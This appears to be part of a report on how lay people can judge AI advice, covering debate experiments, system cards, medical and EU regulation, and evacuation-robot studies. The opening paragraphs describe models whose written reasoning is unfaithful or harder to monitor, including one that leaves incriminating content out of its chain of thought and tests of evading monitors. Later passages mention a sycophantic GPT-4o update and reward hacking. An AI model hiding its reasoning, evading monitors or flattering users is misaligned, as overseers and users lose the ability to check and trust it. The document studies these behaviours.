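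Nobody can simply look inside a model and compare its reasoning with the reasoning it writes out, so researchers search for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several kinds of test. In one, researchers ask two contradictory questions and check whether the model gives the same answer to both, with different reasons each time. In another, they put a hint in the question and check whether the model switches to the hinted answer and builds an argument for it. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports the same improvement and adds that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. It also describes research in which models seemed faithful but left out key factors, so their reasoning was still hard to monitor.

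More capable models will not necessarily have reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company also found Astra better behaved overall. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other developers might copy and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

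Unfaithful reasoning, where a model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer, is sometimes harmless to a lay person. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, distinguish an account of how a model reasoned from a solution that people can check, and point out that a model may provide either without the other. A marked route out of a maze is just as useful if the AI misdescribes how it found it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the argument and treats it as a sign of careful thought. If a chatbot recommends rest because the user sounded reluctant to go to hospital, but gives his sensitivity to light as the reason, he won't find the real reason by reading the explanation more closely.

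### Debate before a judge who knows less

The best reason for hope is that judging an argument can be much easier than producing one. Few people could write a closing speech for a murder trial, but jurors who hear both sides can often tell which is stronger. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debates in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one wins. They hoped that a false position would be harder to defend than a true one if an equally capable opponent was looking for its flaws. Such a debate is designed to show Goldman's novice which of two experts can answer the other's objections.

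*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with debates over questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see.

1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers, and one of two copies of the same model has to defend each answer.
2. Both copies, which have the full story, write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They can quote the story, and a separate tool marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text.
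3. Each copy reads the other's argument and writes another, until there have been three rounds. In some debates the judge can ask questions between rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer and states a level of confidence.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge or another model questions it. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges could not question them, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right.

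When AI models acted as judges, more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. If this also holds for human judges, the abilities that make a single persuasive adviser dangerous could become useful when a second adviser has to argue against it.

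The consultant was wrong half the time. But if a chatbot were right more than 88% of the time, people would do better to follow it blindly than to judge such debates. Debate is most valuable when the adviser is wrong fairly often or when nobody knows how often it is right.

### Tests with lay judges

The judges in that experiment had no access to the story, but they were good readers the researchers had trained and selected. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a topic on which people already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, decided whether claims about it were true. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources the researchers had provided.

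*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each participant judged only one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

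The table shows how often people chose the right answer. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the first figure in each cell is the score of people who answered without help. In the other studies, it is the judges' own score before they read the arguments.

| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
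| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate beat the single adviser every time, but lay judges still made many mistakes. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. They would have gained nearly nine points if the debate had only led them to drop their first answers and guess. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote.

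When a single adviser contradicted people in the COVID-19 study, they switched to its answer 74.7% of the time if it was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.65. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up a right answer about half the time when the adviser was wrong.

Debate helped sceptics and people with mainstream views about equally. Its advantage over a single adviser was much larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance), because the single adviser had made the mainstream group less accurate than before.

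Judges were overconfident with either kind of help. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Debate judges scored 0.231 and the others 0.335. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so even after a debate, people's confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

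Carro and colleagues review several other experiments that failed to find a benefit. In two 2022 studies, short debates between people didn't help judges answer hard reading questions. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

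### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a "prover-verifier game" on school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions under instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns rewards for convincing solutions, which must be right when it is told to be helpful and wrong when it is told to be sneaky. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds the verifier becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that stand up to closer checking.

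The researchers also trained a model solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. This problem differs from the one Wen and colleagues found, because the answers were usually right but people struggled to confirm it.

With the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier had judged them during training. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than the model trained only to be right, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". In a pilot study with design flaws, people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. The method needs problems with known answers, and it failed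 when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover. The experiments used school mathematics, which is unusually easy to check, so it is unclear whether the method would work for medical advice.

### The conditions for success

A debate can protect the judge only if one side is able and willing to attack a wrong answer. In the experiments, researchers ensured this by assigning the right answer to one of the debaters. Even so, when judges in the study by Khan and colleagues chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly. Two copies of one model are also likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and neither can point out a danger that both have missed. Khan and colleagues add that their models had received training that encourages honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models.

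The verifier can fail too. Debate has begun to show promise in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of rebuttal almost made up for a weaker AI judge. But the judge still became less accurate during training, and one of the debaters could easily sway it.

Judges also need evidence they can check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right. Having these quotations may partly explain why their judges did so much better than Carro and colleagues' judges, who had none, although the questions and the judges were also very different. The man with the headache could open an NHS page himself, but hearing two chatbots argue about how often migraines start suddenly doesn't let him verify what either one claims.

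Finally, judging takes time. A session in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes and covered one true-or-false claim. Few people would spend that long on every answer from a chatbot, and some don't have the time. Developers and testers usually do, and Khan and colleagues suggest that developers and testers could use debates to work out the right answers to questions beyond their knowledge. A lay person might then benefit from a debate without reading it, if it helped produce the answer key for testing her chatbot.

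## Publishing explanations and test results for the public

Testing how often a chatbot is right about sudden headaches doesn't help the man with the headache until somebody acts on the result. He could rely on the chatbot less, or its developer could fix the fault. Few users are likely to read test results and decide from them how far to trust a system, though arguments for openness often assume they will. Publication probably helps users mostly through other people who read the results and have the knowledge or power to act on them.

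### Before use, with the advice, and after a failure

Before people use a system, its developer can publish general information about it, such as a single accuracy figure or a system card (a report on a model's tests, limits and risks). For a lay person, this information substitutes for the track record that Goldman's novice would like to have but usually can't collect.

An organisation can also publish its reasons for specific public advice. Suppose a water company uses an AI system to decide that a town should boil its tap water, and posts the reasons online. Most residents can't assess them, but everyone can read the same reasons, so a chemist who notices a mistake can warn the whole town. A chatbot gives its reasons to one person in a private conversation, where a chemist is unlikely to see them.

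After a failure, the organisation can publish an account of what went wrong. After withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because its other tests looked good. The account came too late to help anyone the model had already misled, but other developers could learn from it to test for sycophancy before a release.

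*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that few published system cards log failures and fixes after release. It recommends that developers update the cards as software makers update their lists of changes and known security flaws. Most cards also leave out the software around the model, although the answer a user gets can depend on both.

### From publication to a changed decision

A system card can help a user directly only if she finds it, reads it, understands it, applies it to her own case and changes how much she relies on the system's advice. The man with the headache could fail at any of these steps. He may not know the card exists, or he may find the card for an older version of the chatbot.

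The card can be hard to apply. He can use a figure such as "the chatbot underestimates one emergency in seven" only if he already knows whether he is having an emergency, which is what he asked the chatbot. A warning about sudden headaches would be easier to use, because he knows that his headache was sudden.

Suppose that 5% of users find and read the card, half of those readers understand the part that matters to them, and 40% of those who understand it apply it and change their reliance. The share of all users who change their reliance is then

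5% × 50% × 40% = 1%.

These fractions are invented, but their product is small whenever any one of them is small. Even if every reader understood the card and acted on it, only 5% of users would change what they do.

Some of those changes may be for the worse. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 users one answer each, and 100 of the answers are wrong. If the card changes how much 1% of them, or ten people, rely on the chatbot, on average one of the ten has a wrong answer. If all ten become more suspicious and reject the advice, then on average nine reject good advice. A card that showed users which answers to doubt would prevent many of these mistakes.

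### People who read on behalf of others

An independent tester might read the same card and notice that the developer's tests didn't include sudden headaches. She runs her own test and finds that the chatbot often recommends rest for them. A journalist reports it, a regulator asks questions, and the developer corrects the fault. If the correction removes ten of the 100 wrong answers, ten people benefit without having read anything. Clinicians can also tell patients which questions the chatbot handles badly.

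This indirect route needs far fewer readers. The direct effect depends on what share of users read the card, whereas the indirect effect depends on whether anyone competent does. Suppose 200 specialists read a card and each has a 2% chance of noticing a particular fault. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

In practice, specialists' chances of finding a fault aren't independent, because they often have similar training, and all of them will miss it if the system card leaves out the information that would reveal it. Testers also need access to the system, and somebody has to act on what they find. Regulators need legal powers, the developer needs a reason to respond, and journalists may be more interested in one shocking answer than in a common but dull mistake. But acting on one discovery can protect every user, including those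 who have never heard of system cards.

### What people do with an accuracy figure

Publishing results directly to the public still matters if a short, clear figure can change how much people rely on an AI system. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, and only the real one has to answer questions truthfully.

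The researchers recruited 545 Americans online. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was. They then saw GPT-4's guess for each transcript and chose whether to keep their own or switch. One of their final guesses, picked at random, could earn them $3. The researchers had selected the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. About half the participants learned this number before making their final choices, and the rest knew only that an AI had made the guesses.

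| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Switched to the AI's guess | Change from their own accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 points | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 points | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 points | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | about +10 points | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | about +10 points | 46% |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right on three transcripts out of five. With the worst adviser, switching made them five percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses. Those who knew how bad it was switched less and ended up as accurate as they had been on their own.

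The benefit is less clear when the two groups are compared directly, because both ended at about 25%. The uninformed group had started higher, at about 31%, which must have been chance, since nobody had yet seen any information about the AI. Disclosure can therefore stop a bad adviser from making people do worse than they would on their own, but the informed participants did not do better in the end. Disclosure had a clearer advantage with the adviser that was right 40% of the time, where informed participants finished six points ahead.

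Telling participants how accurate the best adviser was did not help them make full use of it. Those who knew it was right 60% of the time scored only 46%, though they would have scored 60% by copying its every guess. Unaided, they were right about 37% of the time but put their chance of being right at around 60%, so the AI probably seemed no better than they were. People find it hard to use an AI's accuracy figure when they don't know their own. A developer could publish the accuracy of unaided lay people next to the chatbot's so that readers can compare the two.

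The experiment also made the figure unusually easy to use. Participants saw it on the screen when they made their decision, and it described the exact five transcripts they were judging.

### When the test cases are different

Published accuracy figures usually come from a fixed set of test cases, but users ask about other cases. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, argue that such a figure can't show how far to trust a system on questions unlike those in the test. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 900 routine medical questions and 100 emergencies. If it gets every routine question right and half the emergencies wrong, the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%, although its accuracy on emergencies, such as a bleed on the brain, is only 50%.

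*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected lay people's trust in it, but that this effect could change once they had seen how accurate the model was in practice. Someone asking an AI system about a headache seldom gets to see how accurate it is in practice.

A person's own experience with a system can be just as unrepresentative. In a study by He and colleagues, 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Some of them first practised on eight reviews, looking for errors in the AI's advice and in the words it highlighted, and found out after each one whether the advice had been right. The practice was meant to teach them when to rely on the AI, but they relied on it less without getting better at choosing when to do so. People who saw the AI's weaknesses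 early on underestimated it.

The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of those in the main task. A participant who concluded from the practice that the AI was often wrong reasoned sensibly from a misleading sample. Accounts of failures can mislead in the same way. A person who reads about ten cases of dangerous medical advice from chatbots learns that such advice occurs, but not whether it makes up one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. The accounts are most useful when they describe the kind of question the chatbot answered badly.

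### Who reads and understands the documents

There is very little evidence on how many chatbot users open a system card. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) asserts that users, parents, teachers and clinicians are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers when they choose a system. This is plausible, but it is a premise of the paper, not a result. The paper proposes a short label like those on food packaging, with a link to the detailed evidence.

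More is known about whether people can use such documents once they have them. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks in plain terms and explains how to report problems. The researchers tested it on 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and a sample of the American public. Each read either the card or a full report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card, and members of the public preferred it most strongly.

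This shows that a shorter document can help lay people form and defend a view about a system, but not that it would help them judge the system's advice. Participants also received the document and had a reason to read it, whereas most users would probably not find it or not read it.

Simple changes to how developers present numbers can make them easier to understand. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people with weak numeracy understood risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". Shen and colleagues, whom they also cite, redesigned the tables that show a classifier's right and wrong answers. The new tables used familiar terms and arrows to show the reading order, and non-experts understood them much better. But many model cards, which are short documents about individual models, contain few test results to present. A study of the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers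 share models, found that developers often filled in the training details and neglected the test results.

Even short labels can be too technical. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people interviewed about prototype AI labels liked their simplicity but wanted more detail, and disagreed about who the labels were for. Some doubted that anyone without knowledge of machine learning would understand them, but the interviews didn't test this with lay readers.

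### The argument for publishing

The philosopher Onora O'Neill supports openness only under certain conditions. In *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, she warned that a flood of unsorted information can add to people's uncertainty, and that ending secrecy doesn't end deception. She thinks people need information they can assess, so that they can trust those who deserve it and not those who don't. *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), a Royal Society report by a working group that included her, similarly argued that scientific data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable.

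Although lay people can't check the statistics in tests of an advanced AI system, they can check other things, such as whether an outside body ran the tests, whether the developer also published its bad results, and whether the developer kept the promises it made a year earlier. A card that allows none of these checks fails O'Neill's condition, however detailed it is.

Publishing also makes developers easier to hold accountable. If a developer has publicly stated that its chatbot recognises nine emergencies in ten, anyone who finds that it recognises only six in ten can challenge that specific claim. Publication also lets outsiders ask questions that a regulator might miss. A developer could protect its trade secrets by showing its results to a regulator in confidence instead, but the regulator might have too few staff or might not think to ask about sudden headaches.

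Some people also hold that the public has a right to know about systems that influence decisions about their health and safety, whether or not the knowledge improves those decisions. If so, the 1% in the example is irrelevant. A patient may want to know the risks of an operation that she has already decided to have. But a developer could technically satisfy this right with a document that almost nobody can use, so the right is much more valuable if it entitles people to an answer they can understand.

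### The argument against relying on it

*Seeing without Knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits of using transparency to hold algorithms to account. Several apply to system cards. People can see a system's details without understanding them. An organisation can hide an important fact by publishing it among hundreds of unimportant ones. Systems also change, so descriptions of them go out of date.

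Critics also object that transparency can leave individuals to protect themselves by finding the information, interpreting it and acting on it. If a developer publishes a known weakness on page 90 of a card and leaves it unfixed, it may later claim that it warned users. This objection is strong when disclosure replaces repair, but much weaker when the disclosure is to specialists, who can take on most of that work.

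Ananny and Crawford's point about power also applies to the indirect route. Exposing a fault achieves little if nobody can make the developer correct it. Supporters of publication can reply that bad publicity sometimes makes companies fix problems without a legal order, and that courts and regulators need evidence before they can act. That seems right, but accountability still requires people with the authority to use the published evidence. Ananny and Crawford want critics to examine how a system works with the people and institutions around it, as well as its inner workings, and they don't recommend secrecy.

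Publication can also falsely reassure people. Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of a card about an AI model. People found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. The extra length seems to have increased trust without helping readers understand more, much as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Just knowing that a 200-page safety report exists may reassure a user.

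Disclosure can work differently, as in the lie-detection experiment, where people relied less on the worst adviser when they knew its accuracy. They were given one sentence about the adviser's failures in the cases at hand. Developers may be reluctant to put such a sentence on their own products. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* points out that developers write model cards and emphasise intended use and technical performance in them. This is a reason to have someone else choose what goes on the label.

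### The American test: can a professional check it?

US law on medical software attaches legal consequences to whether the reader can check an explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet four criteria:

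- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For software to meet the condition on independent review, FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. FDA thus expects the professional to have general evidence about the system as well as reasons for the particular recommendation.

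Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers gets no such exemption, however well it explains them, and FDA treats it as a device. But FDA has not necessarily checked every chatbot that answers medical questions. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, which is open to argument for general chatbots, and FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. The guidance is also non-binding, and FDA refers to other policies for most of the detail on software for patients.

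FDA also says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the condition on independent review, because even a professional is unlikely to have time for one. It adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, FDA continues to oversee it as a device.

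FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington comments on the 6 January version. It notes that FDA had moved its limit on time-critical software from the criterion on recommendations to the criterion on independent review. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and complains that FDA still hadn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

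The reasoning fits the evidence that explanations help most when the reader can check them. But licensed professionals don't always know enough to do so. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study seldom ranked the right skin disease first without help, so many of them would have struggled to review an AI's diagnosis independently.

### The European duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the information people receive depends on the system and their role in using it. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to sort emergency calls or decide which emergency patients to treat first.

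| Article | Who gets information | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | Notice that it is an AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
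| 86 | People seriously affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by Steptoe, another law firm, confirms that transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date for systems that interact directly with people. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video, however, have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the only amendment to Article 50 itself concerns codes of practice.

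The amendment did not change Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. People may therefore find the right hard to use before then, even though it takes effect earlier.

These duties would do little to help the man with the headache while he reads the chatbot's answer. He already knows he is talking to an AI. The instructions required by Article 13 go to organisations, and a general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for emergency triage may not be high-risk. Article 86 covers decisions an organisation makes about a person, but he is making his own decision. If a hospital used an AI triage system and sent him home, he might be entitled to an explanation, but only after the decision.

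For chatbots, the amendment does more for the indirect route. It puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts to help, and order the company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can also fine companies that break the rules, and it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision, which users would most likely hear about on the news.

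## Time pressure, evacuation and disaster warnings

Published test results and new laws take months or years to change how people use AI. Someone who hears that a tsunami may be coming has hours at most, and someone who smells smoke may have minutes. They have to act on advice they can't properly check, so it helps to know how much they can safely doubt it.

### How sure a person must be to stay

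Suppose a woman in a beach hotel hears that a tsunami may be on its way. She can walk uphill or stay where she is. If she stays and the wave comes, the cost is 100. If she leaves and no wave comes, the cost is 1, which stands for a wasted evening. If the probability of danger is p, staying costs her 100 × p on average and leaving costs her 1 − p. She should leave whenever

100 × p > 1 − p,

which is true when p is more than 1/101, or just under 1%. In general, the threshold is L ÷ (S + L), where S is the cost of wrongly staying and L is the cost of needlessly leaving. A ratio of 100 to 1 is modest when one of the mistakes can kill her. At 10,000 to 1, she should leave if the risk is any higher than one in 10,001.

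Suppose she thinks the probability of danger is 20% and asks a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is danger. In 1,000 situations like hers, 200 are dangerous, and the chatbot wrongly advises staying in 10 of them. The other 800 are safe, and it advises staying in 760 of those. If it tells her to stay, the probability of danger is 10 ÷ 770, or about 1.3%. That is still above the threshold, so she should walk uphill anyway.

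This chatbot is no use to her, because she should leave whichever answer it gives. Its reassurance would justify staying only if it were right more than 96% of the time. A much less reliable adviser can justify leaving. If she had put the danger at only 0.5%, she would have been right to stay without advice, but a warning from an adviser that is right two thirds of the time would have raised her estimate just above the threshold for leaving.

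These figures depend on how likely she thought danger was before she got the advice. If she had put it at one in 10,000, even an alarm from an adviser that is right 99% of the time would not quite justify leaving. But whatever her starting estimate, she has to be 99% sure that she is safe before she stays, so a 1% chance of danger, after she has taken everything into account, is enough reason to leave. Reassuring advice therefore has to meet a much higher standard than alarming advice.

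The lesson doesn't hold when leaving is dangerous. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review of work on robots that lead people out of buildings, notes that people should shelter where they are during a tornado or a shooting. Moving a frail relative or driving through floodwater can also do serious harm. If the harm of leaving needlessly were 50 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 50 ÷ 150, or one third. At a 20% risk, the woman should stay unless she learns more. The same chatbot becomes very useful, because its advice to leave would raise her estimate of the risk to about 83% and its advice to stay would lower it to 1.3%. But a false alarm could now do half as much harm as a false reassurance.

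### Following a robot through smoke

It is hard to test whether frightened people weigh advice like this, because researchers have to make an emergency convincing without putting anyone at risk. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) came closer than most in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. They invited people into a building one at a time and had a robot guide each of them to a meeting room. In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly. When a fire alarm then went off, all 26 followed the robot's directions out, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier.

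*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which a hidden researcher controlled. In some runs it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one. While each participant sat in the meeting room reading a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke. When participants opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which had exit signs.

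Smaller follow-ups brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. For several of these volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Georgia Tech reports that people still followed it once the smoke appeared. They began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. In one version, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Some people followed even that direction, and most did not take the safe option of leaving the way they had come in. Not taking that exit doesn't by itself show reliance on the robot, since a person might instead stand still and wait for help.

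Only 13 people in the experiment had seen the robot fail, and all of them still followed it. If 79% of people would follow a robot in those circumstances, all 13 would do so about one time in 20. So the experiment is good evidence that most people like these students would follow, but it can't rule out that the earlier failure would put off one person in five.

Following the robot also may not have been a mistake. The way participants had come in led through the smoke, and the robot pointed to a real exit in another direction, so someone who knew nothing else about the building might reasonably have tried that exit. Only the version with the dark room clearly tested whether people would follow wrong directions.

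The participants may not have felt in danger either. They knew they were in an experiment, though the researchers had hidden its purpose, and they may have assumed that a university would keep them safe. They may also have followed the robot out of obedience. The experimenters had asked them to follow it earlier, so its directions during the alarm could have seemed like further instructions from the experimenters. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. If so, people would probably be less likely to obey a chatbot they had opened on their own phone, though an official-looking warning app might have some of the same authority.

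A later experiment with more people found almost the same rate of following. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was an ordinary study with a robot. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. Across the various versions of the experiment, about 95% of the 112 participants followed it. The experiment mainly compared individuals with groups and one design of evacuation robot with another, so it confirms that people tend to follow a robot in an apparent fire but is weaker evidence that the robot's past mistakes don't matter.

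In computer simulations, a robot's past mistakes do affect whether people follow it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports a simulation in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit. If the robot had made no mistakes and nobody else was around, 75% followed it. This fell to 60% if it had made mistakes earlier, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to less than 12% if both were true. People at a computer are in no danger from simulated smoke, so they may weigh the evidence more patiently. The physical experiment by Robinette and colleagues also had a robot, smoke and exit signs but no crowd, and participants might have behaved quite differently if other people had been leaving by the front door.

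### Reasons given in a hurry

The robot in the simulation could persuade some people to follow it again by giving a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the least favourable version of the simulation, in which the robot had led people on a pointless figure of eight around office cubicles and the crowd was running the other way. A countdown showed the time left to get out. The researchers showed each of 240 online participants one of four messages, and took the comparison figure for no message from their earlier work.

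| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages differed significantly from no message, so an empty reason may have no effect. The claim about the closest exit nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed a robot that had just got lost, even though nobody could check the claim and it wasn't really true, because both exits were equally far away. Since the robot's exit was as good as the crowd's, the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed if the robot had led them somewhere worse.

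In a second experiment with 120 people, a longer message explained how the robot knew where the exits were. It persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation, a considerable delay given that participants in the first experiment took only 30 to 37 seconds on average to get out. An explanation detailed enough to check may take too long to be useful in a fire, but people mostly have to take a short one on trust.

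### Deciding against the clock

Researchers can study time pressure more precisely with puzzles than with experiments that use smoke. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked American online workers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them, so a lay person could work out the answer given enough time. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a less effective one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, and each time it gave a short reason that was easy to check. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the less effective one.

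In the main experiment, all 316 participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, but only about half saw timers. One timer counted down the 20 minutes and another showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. If someone took longer, the numbers turned red and nothing else happened. In the table, "poor advice" means a recommendation that was wrong or second best.

| Help given | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Poor advice accepted, no timers | Poor advice accepted, timers |
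|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after an initial answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Participants who saw the advice first accepted much more of the poor advice when they had timers (p = 0.008). Even so, the scores suggest that AI advice is more useful to people in a hurry. Time pressure lowered the scores of people without AI help by 15 points, and the scores of people who saw the advice first by only 3. Seeing the advice first raised scores by 11 points without timers and by 23 points with them. Half of the poor advice recommended a medicine that worked, and someone in a hurry may sensibly settle for that.

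An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in overreliance with timers (56%, compared with 51% without them). Each person did both timed and untimed rounds, and those who had worked against a timer kept working fast after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect.

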